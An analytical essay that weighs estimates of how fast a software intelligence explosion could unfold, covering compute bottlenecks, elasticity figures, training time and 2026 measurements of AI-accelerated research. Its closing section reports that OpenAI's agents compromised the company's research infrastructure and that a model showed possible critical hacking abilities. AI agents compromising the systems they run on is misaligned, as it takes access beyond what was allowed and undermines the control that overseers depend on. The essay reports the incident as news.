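In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast and how large such an explosion would be. A reader objected in a comment that half the inputs to one of the main estimates were guesses from five laboratory employees. The reader thought crude estimates could be useful, but that the paper's formal presentation might make them look better supported than they were.

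Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI have since looked at language models directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers, which gave a central estimate above the one for computer vision and a 90% range entirely above 1. But papers are a poor measure of the work done inside AI companies, and counting only those on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For instance, the residual connections widely used in language models drew on work in computer vision.

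Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input and staff for the rest, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This estimate may be too low, because academic research also contributed to OpenAI's progress and probably grew more slowly than the company did. If AI adds only labour while the computing for experiments stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill cut all their estimates to about a third of their original values, which puts all of them below 1.

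Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the underlying equation works at such speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It also represents better AI as more workers, although an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would contribute very little to research. They think better evidence will have to come from experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many software improvements they find.

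## Could scarce computing or incomplete automation stretch the year?

The calculation behind Shulman's estimate of months counts only labour as an input to research. AI research also needs computing, because researchers usually have to test a new training method to learn whether it works. If AI supplies millions of extra researchers while the number of chips stays the same, many of them will have to wait to run experiments. This bottleneck is the most serious reason to think the transition could take years. Shulman allowed for this when he told Patel that any other input the loop needs would eventually hold the loop back.

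In 2023 Shulman did not think computing was the main cost yet. He said that companies like DeepMind had spent more on salaries than on experiments, though spending on computing had recently grown much faster. When Patel asked about ideas that need a $10 million trial run, Shulman accepted that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but he expected AI researchers to rely more on small networks and on short maths and programming problems, and to generalise from those.

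### More researchers with the same chips

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, here computing (K) and labour (L), each measured relative to today. With equal weights, research runs at (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ) times today's speed, where ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times the labour with the same computing multiplies speed by 2/(1 + 1/100), or 1.98, and even unlimited labour would only double it. At an elasticity of 1, speed rises with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the speed. The table shows the speed-up for several elasticities, including with 10,000 times the labour, roughly what Shulman's count of AI workers implies.

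| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against an explosion driven by software alone. In US manufacturing, labour and machinery have an elasticity of about 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck of that strength would stop the explosion before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson quotes the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) but says he isn't sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure.

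A rough calculation gives a somewhat larger gain. It assumes that software now doubles in eight months, that each doubling takes 30% more work than the last, and that unlimited AI labour arrives tomorrow. At an elasticity of 0.71, software doubles almost five times in the first year, a gain of about 30-fold, and then progress slows. At 0.5 it doubles two or three times, and at 0.83 about ten times, which is roughly Shulman's thousandfold gain. Whether that gain fits into a year therefore depends on fairly small differences in the elasticity.

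Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories respond by buying far more computing per employee, computing must be a good replacement for labour. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 on this basis, which would mean there is no hard bottleneck.

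But experiments get bigger as the leading models do. When Whitfill and Wu counted not raw computing but experiments close to the size of a leading model, the elasticity was about zero. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without extra experiments. With any elasticity below 1, software alone can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

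The data are too thin to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant from year to year, and they warn that it could make the estimate of zero badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, although even 0.89 allows a speed-up of about 300-fold in the formula above.

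Davidson thinks manufacturing studies are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. They typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

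Davidson also argues that counting chips understates how many experiments a laboratory can run, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments of a given capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the frontier matter. But those have been getting scarcer for ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing, and software still kept improving. Davidson concludes that the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case scarce computing would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion.

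His ten years of evidence are weaker than they look, because total computing grew enormously over the same period. The ceiling also depends on the formula's equal weights. At the manufacturing elasticity, lowering computing's weight to one quarter raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 32, while raising it to two-thirds, the share Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, lowers the ceiling to 2.8.

Davidson put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. Aschenbrenner had forecast a gain of that size. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden reach similar conclusions, measured in years of progress. They think a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

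### Did software improve because computers grew?

Shulman conceded that some measured software progress depends on having more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most of it may. An earlier study had found that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the innovations made less than a twofold difference, and everything they tested had a combined effect of less than tenfold.

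The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about eight times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 350-fold at the amount of computing a typical notable model used in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. The switch to transformers, together with a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

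A laboratory that keeps using the same design on ever larger computers can therefore appear to make steady software progress without discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern models that improves by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too, and the eight-month doubling time that Shulman started from would be too short.

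That doesn't rule out a software explosion. A laboratory with a huge data centre would get the full benefit of an innovation as important as the transformer as soon as it adopted it, because it already has the necessary scale. But finding such an innovation would be difficult, because an idea that is valuable at full size may look ordinary or even harmful in a small experiment. Researchers might therefore have to test many candidates in large training runs. This weakens Shulman and Davidson's hope that AI researchers can learn most of what they need from small models.

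The evidence comes from small experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from the trend. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that followed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute as a separate bottleneck from experimental compute, so a laboratory might have enough chips to test its ideas but too few to benefit from them in training.

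### Training takes time

The later doublings in Shulman's argument take weeks or days, but large training runs can take months. Suppose a run takes three months and a laboratory must finish one before starting the next. If it uses every efficiency gain to improve the model, it completes four runs in a year. If it splits each doubling evenly between a better model and a shorter run, the runs take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them can be completed in a little over ten months.

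Training time alone does not push the total past a year in this example, but avoiding the delay uses up half of each gain. Developers can avoid it while losing less of the gain if they fine-tune a finished model, give it better tools or make it run faster, instead of training a new one from the beginning. They would still need time to check that each new system worked before relying on it for the next round of research.

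### The work that AI cannot do

If a tenth of research work cannot go any faster, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, however quickly AI does the rest. Speeding up the other nine tenths a hundredfold would make research 9.2 times as fast overall. If a fifth of the work cannot go any faster, the limit is fivefold.

Patel suggested to Shulman that the slowest part of an organisation sets its pace, so AI that falls short of OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever in anything important would not speed up OpenAI much. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in this. He compared it with self-driving cars, which save the driver's wages but are worthless if they crash ten times as often as people do.

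Shulman expected AI to bring useful gains before it fully automated research. He said it could take over programming outside a researcher's speciality, which would free time for the hard problems, and could write training exercises in bulk. He added that much of machine learning is engineering and experiment, which keep hundreds of employees busy. Patel remained unconvinced because he thought a handful of people had produced most of the big breakthroughs. Shulman agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average.

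Shulman's main answer was that if bottlenecks keep AI from helping much until it can do everything, progress stays slow for longer and then speeds up more abruptly. This would lengthen the early part of Shulman's intelligence explosion but hardly affect Davidson's final year, which starts after full automation.

The share of research tasks that require a human can also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models better technology as both increasing the research each chip can do and leaving fewer tasks to humans. If the human share falls from one tenth to one twentieth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. However, the model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, which would remain a bottleneck even if no tasks required a human.

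Recent experience partly supports both men. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's Codex agent helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff still criticised the agents' research judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) describes a test that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of credits to investigate them. Unlike most tests of AI research, this one requires agents to abandon failed approaches and decide for themselves what counts as success.

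### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that accelerating growth rarely lasts, and that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He says that good ideas become harder to find, growing processes run into bottlenecks and physical limits, and large increases in computing have often produced only modest gains in performance.

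Shulman's version already includes part of this, since he assumed that each doubling takes more work than the last. It also needs only about ten fast doublings before progress slows, and chips have gone through about twenty. Those twenty show that a technology can improve a millionfold, but they came at a fairly steady pace, so they don't show that each doubling can keep taking less time than the last. Thorstad is right that this acceleration has little precedent in modern industry.

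### How much AI speeds up research now

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without needing human help, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Their success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' abilities are very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75% failure rate for the code that serves models to users.

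These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. Suppose tasks of about three hours fill half of a researcher's day and agents complete 46% of them. That saves 23% of the day, so the researcher works 1.3 times as fast. If every attempt also takes half an hour to check, the gain falls to less than 1.2 times. The success rate also covers only tasks that staff chose to delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate.

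The amount of work agents do is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But very little of the agents' work was high-level planning, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks and computing may matter more as other constraints ease.

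*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by the time a person would need. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

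The newest estimate of the overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

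This measure is closer to what Shulman had in mind than a count of finished tasks, because it already includes the effects of human and computing bottlenecks. If software efficiency had been doubling every eight months, a 1.9-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to a little over four months, the pace he expected once AI was contributing heavily. The conversion is loose, since the index measures what models can do, not how efficient their software is. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

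The estimate is still uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the benchmarks mainly cover well-specified tasks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a doubling of speed is too small to test the ceilings that worry Epoch AI. Even with an elasticity of 0.71, research could speed up by another factor of almost three before reaching the ceiling.

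### Slowing down on purpose

Shulman and Davidson both estimated how long the transition would take if nobody held it back. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for safety rules to be mandatory, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again later that month, and in November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, proposed that laboratories agree on limits.

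A single two-week pause would add only about two weeks, so laboratories would have to slow down repeatedly to stretch months into the years that Shulman wanted. For example, spending three months on safety tests before each of ten doublings would add two and a half years.

The limit would also have to cover more than one model. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59% in the following week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, and this made up for about 85% of the drop.
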